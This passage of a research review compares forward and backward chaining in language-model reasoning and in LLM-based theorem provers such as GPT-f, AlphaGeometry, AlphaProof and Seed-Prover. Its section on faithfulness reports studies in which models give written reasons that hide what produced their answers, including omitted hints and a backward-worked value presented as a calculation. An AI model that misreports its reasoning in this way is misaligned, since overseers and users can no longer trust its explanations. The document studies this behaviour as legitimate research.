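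GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, well below the cap. A proof at depth 22 uses about 2,400 rules and 3,200 facts. These models can't have written out the whole proof, because 20,000 tokens leave fewer than four for each rule or fact. They must have either done a large part of the work without writing it down or skipped it.

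Raising the cap alone would probably change little for models that stop so early. Asking for every step might help more, but a complete proof with explanations would hardly fit under the cap at depth 22, where just copying the program takes 62,000 tokens. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher cap could raise accuracy at the greater depths.

A Prolog interpreter runs the largest programs in about half a second, so a model that could run code would not need to solve them in prose. Developers released all eight models between February and April 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The depths at which accuracy collapsed describe these eight models under these limits and may not hold for newer ones.

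### Separating depth from length

Longer proofs come with longer programs, so the main results don't show which of the two causes the errors. The researchers therefore generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at different depths within each, which changed the depth of the required proof but kept the program the same. The table gives the average percent accuracy of four models with downloadable weights (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models).

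| Depth of the query | Program grows with depth | Program of fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

Accuracy falls with both length and depth. In the last column, it falls by 17 points although the length stays the same. In the first row, it falls by almost 14 points although the task is only to check whether a single fact is present. In a statistical model of the results, length has a somewhat larger effect than depth.

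In a long program, most of the rules are irrelevant to a shallow query, so the apparent effect of length includes the effect of distraction. A deeper query also needs more rules, so the effect of depth includes the effect of a larger proof. Comparing a deep, narrow proof with a shallow, wide one that uses the same number of rules would vary depth alone.

The decline in accuracy in the last column weakly suggests that the models do not derive everything before looking at the query. A reasoner that did would do the same work for every query in a program, so its accuracy should vary little. The decline fits both backward chaining and forward chaining that stops as soon as it reaches the query.

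### Right answers with the wrong reasons

To answer "unprovable" for the right reason, a model has to find the fact that the researchers changed. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 queries unprovable. Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked the reasons it gave:

| Reason given | Answers |
|---|---|
| The fact that was actually missing | 34 |
| Another statement, which was in fact provable | 21 |
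| A vague or incomplete argument | 15 |
| No reasoning, only the answer | 14 |

OpenAI does not publish GPT-5.5's full traces, so these are summaries of its reasoning. GPT-5.5 itself sorted the cases, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand. The 29 answers with vague or absent reasons could rest on a correct search that the summary left out. The 21 that name a provable statement are more telling, because the stated reason cannot justify the answer. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose traces are public, only 11 percent of the correct "unprovable" answers mentioned the missing fact.

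Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, so a false reason can still be faithful. If a model overlooks a fact and answers "unprovable" as a result, its statement that the fact is missing is false but faithful. The same statement would be unfaithful if the model had already decided on "unprovable" and then looked for a fact to blame, and readers can't tell from the wording alone which of these happened.

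A model's reasoning often reads just as consistently when it fails, so fluency does not show that the answer is sound. Kargupta and colleagues found that logical coherence scored 0.79 higher in people's correct traces than in their incorrect ones, but the gap for models was only 0.18. Checking was a better sign, since models verified their individual steps much less in traces that ended in a wrong answer.

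The apparent structure of a trace can also mislead. Lee and colleagues compared the connections readers see between steps with measurements of how strongly each step affects later ones inside the model, and the two did not match. A sentence may therefore begin with "so" and follow logically from the line above even if the model did not use that line to produce it.

### Answers that come before the reasons

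Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer immediately. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested an Anthropic model this way on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On three sets, including easy school science questions, the answer changed less than 10 percent of the time when the model saw the whole chain of reasoning instead of part or none of it. On algebra word problems, it changed more than 60 percent of the time. The model had apparently reached many of the easy answers before it wrote the reasoning, but it needed the text for much of the algebra.

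This makes short proofs in particular harder to interpret, such as those on PrOntoQA, which most of the small models tested in 2026 could solve without writing any steps. Such a proof may run in order from facts to goal because the model is explaining an answer it already has.

Another kind of test influences a model's answer in a way the model is unlikely to mention in its explanation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged worked examples so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern.

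Reasoning models, too, sometimes write out a route to an answer that leaves out what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, the text presented some other route to the answer.

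When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a value for a cosine, the network worked backward from the user's suggestion, but the written solution presented the value as the result of an ordinary calculation. An annotator who saw only the text would label the reasoning forward chaining.

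## Theorem provers built on language models

In the provers described here, a language model suggests steps or whole proofs, and a proof assistant checks them. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every inference is valid, so it rejects false steps even when they sound plausible. Most of these provers use Lean, the proof language in which An and colleagues compared two orders of proof steps.

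### One proof, two scripts

Suppose p is true, p implies q, and q implies r. To prove r in Lean, a user writes a script of proof commands called tactics. In the script below, `hp`, `hpq` and `hqr` are names for the three given statements, and the text after each dash is a comment.

```
example (p q r : Prop) (hp : p) (hpq : p → q) (hqr : q → r) : r := by
  apply hqr     -- the goal was r and is now q
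  apply hpq     -- the goal is now p
  exact hp      -- nothing is left to prove
```

This is backward chaining. As the Lean community's *Basic tactics / assumptions* explains, `apply` matches the goal with a rule's conclusion and returns the rule's conditions as subgoals. The forward script adds facts instead:

```
example (p q r : Prop) (hp : p) (hpq : p → q) (hqr : q → r) : r := by
  have hq : q := hpq hp     -- q is now a known fact
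  have hr : r := hqr hq     -- r is now a known fact
  exact hr
```

Both scripts build the same proof. Tactics construct an expression called a proof term, which Lean's core program then checks (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The first script produces `hqr (hpq hp)`, which means "use hqr on the result of using hpq on hp". The second produces an expression that names the two intermediate results, and replacing the names with what they stand for gives `hqr (hpq hp)`. The proof term records which statements depend on which, but not whether someone found them by working forward or backward.

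Lean's interface favours the backward style. It displays the remaining goals after every tactic, and the university lesson *LoVe Demo 3* (Brown CS1715) calls tactics a backward proof mechanism. The goal also narrows the choice of `apply` steps, since Lean rejects a rule whose conclusion doesn't match it. `have` steps aren't limited in this way, because countless true statements would be valid additions.

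A forward step can't make a provable goal unprovable. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025), which describes a program that searches backward exhaustively, points out that forward steps never need backtracking but take "prescience" to choose. A backward step, however, can replace a true goal with a false one. For example, a prover that tries to prove 2 < 10 by way of a number in between might pick 12, and it would then have to prove 12 < 10, which is false.

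According to *Small Scale Reflection for the Working Lean User* (2024), backward proofs are prevalent in proof assistants, but users trained in pure mathematics often prefer to work forward. *Towards a Mathematics Formalisation Assistant using Large Language Models* (2022) notes that complex Lean proofs usually mix the two styles: they build up to the theorem through a series of `have` statements, each of which is proved backward.

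A `have` line in a Lean proof may not be a forward step. A user can state a claim q before knowing how to prove it and write `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. In that case q is a subgoal, even though it appears in the script where a derived fact would. Many recent provers use `have` this way, so counting `apply` and `have` lines would not show whether a prover searched forward or backward.

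### GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search

The early systems searched backward. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) presented GPT-f, a prover for Metamath, a simpler proof language. Every step in a Metamath proof substitutes expressions for the variables in a known theorem. Polu and Sutskever note that such steps can run forward from the axioms or backward from the goal, and they chose backward because it suits proof search more naturally. GPT-f learned to work in that direction because every training example consisted of a goal followed by the step that a human proof used on it.

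One of their examples is the goal 3 + 2 = 5. A suitable theorem says that two things are equal if both equal a third. Matching the theorem with the goal supplies 3 + 2 and 5, but the model has to generate the third expression. If it proposes 4 + 1, the checker returns two subgoals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The definition of 5 proves the second, and the search continues with the first.

GPT-f keeps a queue of open goals and repeats these steps:

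1. Take the goal whose chain of steps from the original theorem has the highest total log probability.
2. Have the model suggest 32 steps for it.
3. Discard the steps that the checker rejects, and add the subgoals of the others to the queue.

In GPT-f's standard setting, a proof attempt ends after 128 goals. The best version proved 56 percent of the theorems in a test set, compared with 21 percent for the best earlier system. The score reflects a larger model, more training text and more search, and there was no forward-chaining version to compare it with.

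The earlier system had benefited from training on theorems that a program generated by working forward. *Adversarial Learning to Reason in an Arbitrary Logic* (2022) explains why its theorem generator works backward instead. Proof by cases derives C from three statements: "A or B", "A implies C" and "B implies C". A program that combines statements at random will rarely have three that fit this pattern. A program working backward can apply the rule to any C, which leaves it three statements to prove.

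Every subgoal of a step needs a proof, and Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, built their search around this requirement. GPT-f picks one goal at a time from its queue. HyperTree Proof Search picks a tactic for the main goal, then a tactic for each of the resulting subgoals, and so on until it has a complete plan that ends in unexplored goals. It expands all of these, and a second model, the critic, estimates how likely each new goal is to have a proof that the system can find. The value of a goal g under a tactic is the product of the values of its subgoals:

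v(g) = v(g₁) × v(g₂) × … × v(gₖ)

Two subgoals with values of 0.9 and 0.5 have a combined value of 0.45. Lample and colleagues multiply the values, assuming for simplicity that the subgoals are independent. The search then updates the values up to the main goal and uses them to choose its next plan.

On Metamath, a model trained only on human proofs proved 65.4 percent of the test theorems with this search, compared with 56.5 percent for GPT-f. It proved 82.6 percent after further training on its own attempts at those theorems, without seeing human proofs of them. Both systems search backward, so the gain came from choosing goals better and from learning during the search.

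### Forward chaining in geometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind prover that combines a conventional forward-chaining engine with a small language model. The engine derives everything it can from the given statements. If the results don't include the goal, the language model suggests a point to add to the diagram, and the engine runs again.

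Suppose the goal is to show that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. The engine derives all it can without reaching the goal, so the model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Now BD = DC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. All three pairs of sides are equal, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

Unlike the engine, the language model has the goal in its input, so its choice of points can be goal-directed. The system works backward only after the search, when a traceback procedure follows the proof from the goal to the facts it used and removes everything else. In a problem from the 2004 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), this traceback showed that one of the given conditions was unnecessary.

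Traceback also produced the training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, ran the engine on them, and traced derived facts back to the conditions needed to prove them. About 9 million of the resulting proofs used points that the statement of the fact did not involve, and these proofs became examples of helpful extra points.

The table shows how many of 30 olympiad problems each version solved.

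| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| With algebra for angles, ratios and lengths | 14 |
| With algebra and extra points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| With algebra and extra points from human-designed rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry (algebra and extra points from the trained model) | 25 |

Every row uses forward chaining, so the table shows the value of algebra and of well-chosen points. It doesn't compare forward with backward search.

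Geometry suits forward chaining because the rules don't create new points. A diagram with ten points has 45 segments and therefore at most 990 equalities between two different segments. Other kinds of statement add to the total, but it stays finite, and the engine usually derives everything within seconds or at most a few minutes. In most of mathematics, deriving everything would never end, because from a = b alone a prover could get a + 1 = b + 1, a + 2 = b + 2 and so on. AlphaGeometry leaves the choice of new points, which is unlimited, to the language model. Its restricted language for stating problems covers about three quarters of the IMO's geometry problems and excludes others, such as geometric inequalities.

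Seed-Geometry, a later system that ByteDance describes in *Seed-Prover* (2025), has the same basic design but hides the goal from its language model, which sees only the diagram when it suggests a point. The developers found that this made training and solving more manageable. Seed-Geometry solved 43 of 50 IMO problems, one more than AlphaGeometry 2. But it also had a different language model and a new engine about 100 times as fast as its predecessor's, so the scores don't show how much the goal would have helped.

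### AlphaProof

For the other fields of olympiad mathematics, DeepMind built AlphaProof, which searches over Lean goals. Its network takes the current goals and known facts as input, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps are left. The search tree has the AND-OR structure of classical backward chaining. If one subgoal seems to need three more steps and another eight, the pair counts as eight steps away. The search prioritizes the subgoal that looks hardest, which saves work on the easy ones if the hard one is unprovable.

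AlphaProof can still take forward steps within this backward search, because a tactic may introduce a new fact or object. In an example from Hubert and colleagues, the tactic defines p as the smallest factor of n! + 1, the standard first step in proving that some prime is larger than n. Like the midpoint D and the expression 4 + 1, this object does not appear in the goal, and matching rules with the goal or applying them to the facts would not produce it.

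AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, after two to three days of problem-specific training on each. Its solutions and AlphaGeometry 2's together earned a silver-medal score. AlphaProof also proved 28 percent of the test portion of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American undergraduate competition, when given two minutes per problem on one Google chip, and 56 percent when given 500 days per problem.

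### Sketches and lemmas

Other systems plan the proof before they search for its details. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, had the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 describe a proof in ordinary language and turn it into a Lean sketch with the details missing. For the problem about p, q and r, a sketch could look like this:

```
  have hq : q := by sorry
  have hr : r := by sorry
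  exact hr
```

A smaller model then proves q from the given statements, and r from the given statements plus q. The sketch is written in forward order, and each part can use the earlier ones. But DeepSeek-V3 chose these parts because they lead to the theorem, so they are subgoals, and the smaller model treats each one as a separate goal.

Ren and colleagues used the completed proofs and their plans to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes both a plan and a full proof by itself. Early in reinforcement learning, the model's proofs often departed from the plans it had just written. The researchers therefore added a reward for including every planned `have` statement, and report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps. Evidently, a model does not reliably follow its written plan unless it is trained to.

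The finished model proved 88.9 percent of miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. It also proved 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench. Without the written reasoning, it proved 78.3 percent of miniF2F and 16 PutnamBench problems. The comparison shows that reasoning before writing the proof helps, but it does not separate the effects of forward and backward reasoning, since the plans can contain both.

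ByteDance's Seed-Prover has a setting for hard problems that comes closer to forward chaining. It first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem without committing to any approach. If the task is to find all functions that satisfy an equation, for example, it might conjecture that such a function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each conjecture, keeps the proved ones as lemmas, and uses them to propose more. After days of computation, it has several thousand facts and selects a few hundred of them to prove the theorem.

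The conjecturing stage builds up facts before the system chooses a route to the goal. The goal still guides this stage, because the proposing model is given the whole problem and a language model later scores the lemmas for relevance. At the 2025 IMO, Seed-Prover proved one problem in its medium setting, which mainly refines the proof and its difficult lemmas, and two more in a setting that adds the conjectures. That setting also used far more computation, so the two extra proofs can't be credited to forward exploration alone.

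*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a successor that works from the theorem down to smaller and smaller lemmas. One model writes a proof in ordinary language, another turns it into a sketch with at least three lemmas, and a third tries to prove or disprove each lemma in Lean. If the third model can't settle a lemma, the system breaks that lemma down in the same way. If a lemma turns out to be false, the system revises the sketch. Although the search starts from the theorem, the finished Lean file puts the lemmas first, because Lean requires each lemma to come before the theorem that uses it.

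The full system proved 88 percent of the problems in PutnamBench, while the Lean model alone proved 54 percent. Breaking problems down probably accounts for much of the difference, but the full system also had proofs in ordinary language to work from and could retry every lemma.

### The strongest provers of 2026

PutnamBench no longer distinguishes between the best systems, since several had reported proofs of all 672 problems by the end of September, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). One of them is Aleph Prover, which *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes as planning subproblems, checking them in Lean and updating an overall plan. Its planning starts from the goal, though the proofs of the subproblems may run in either direction. AxiomProver proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, but its developers published the proofs without a full description of the system. Its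 search direction is unknown because it can't be determined from the proofs alone.

Scores from different provers are also poor evidence about direction because budget has a large effect on them. On the leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), Aleph Prover solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400.

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compared the results and costs of provers using the same model. Their system, h1, does not prescribe a plan, decomposition or search procedure. A general-purpose model edits a Lean file, receives the errors and open goals after every edit, and can search Lean's library of known theorems. When a submitted proof fails, the model summarises its findings and continues. The main comparison was with Goedel-Architect, which draws up a network of lemmas and assigns them to separate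 agents. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems in a single run at an estimated $1.08 each, while Goedel-Architect solved 597 as the best of four runs, at $1.47.

With stronger models, h1 solved 90 of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, all six problems of the 2026 IMO, and eight problems listed as open in a collection of research conjectures. Strong models therefore often do not need a prescribed decomposition, although the more structured systems solved a few problems that h1 did not solve with the same model.

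This result concerns who organises the proof, not whether the proof is built forward from known facts or backward from the goal. Inside h1, a model can reduce the goal with `apply`, add facts with `have`, or write a sketch and fill it in. The comparison with Goedel-Architect does not show which of these the model does.

The interface had a much larger effect than the prescribed workflow. On 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 in h1 but only 18 in a system that makes it rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. Any test comparing forward chaining with goal-directed search would have to keep such details the same.

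### What the checker changes

None of these papers reports an experiment that changes only the direction of the search. A fair experiment would give the same model the same theorems and budget, but let it only reduce the current goal to subgoals in one version and only add facts that follow directly from known ones in the other. A third version could also work forward but hide the goal from the model, which would separate the effect of direction from the effect of knowing the goal.

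Even this experiment would measure what works with a checker, which can pick out a rare valid proof from many failed attempts. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a valid proof, 8,192 attempts have a 99.97 percent chance of producing at least one. Without a checker, someone would have to find the few valid proofs among thousands of invalid ones.

Checking also limits the harm from mistakes. A prover wastes some time on a false lemma, but a model reasoning without a checker may build the rest of its argument on it. Seed-Prover can try thousands of speculative conjectures because Lean filters out those it can't prove, and a backward search can try 32 steps on every goal because the checker discards invalid ones immediately. Either strategy might do much worse in an unchecked chain of thought.

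However, a checker doesn't identify which valid steps are useful. InstructGPT's typical mistake was to take a valid step that didn't help, such as deriving "Alex is a vumpus" when the goal was to determine whether Alex is hot. Lean would accept that as a `have` step. The prover still needs a search algorithm, or a good choice by the model, to get back to the goal.

In most of these systems, the setup also at least partly determines whether the model works forward or backward. GPT-f learned only to produce steps that reduce a given goal, AlphaGeometry's model never carries out the deductions, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote sketches because its prompt asked for them. The models in h1 have the most freedom, but they see a list of open goals after every edit, which encourages them to work on those goals. A model that works backward in Lean may therefore be responding to that list, and might not work backward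 on a problem in plain English.
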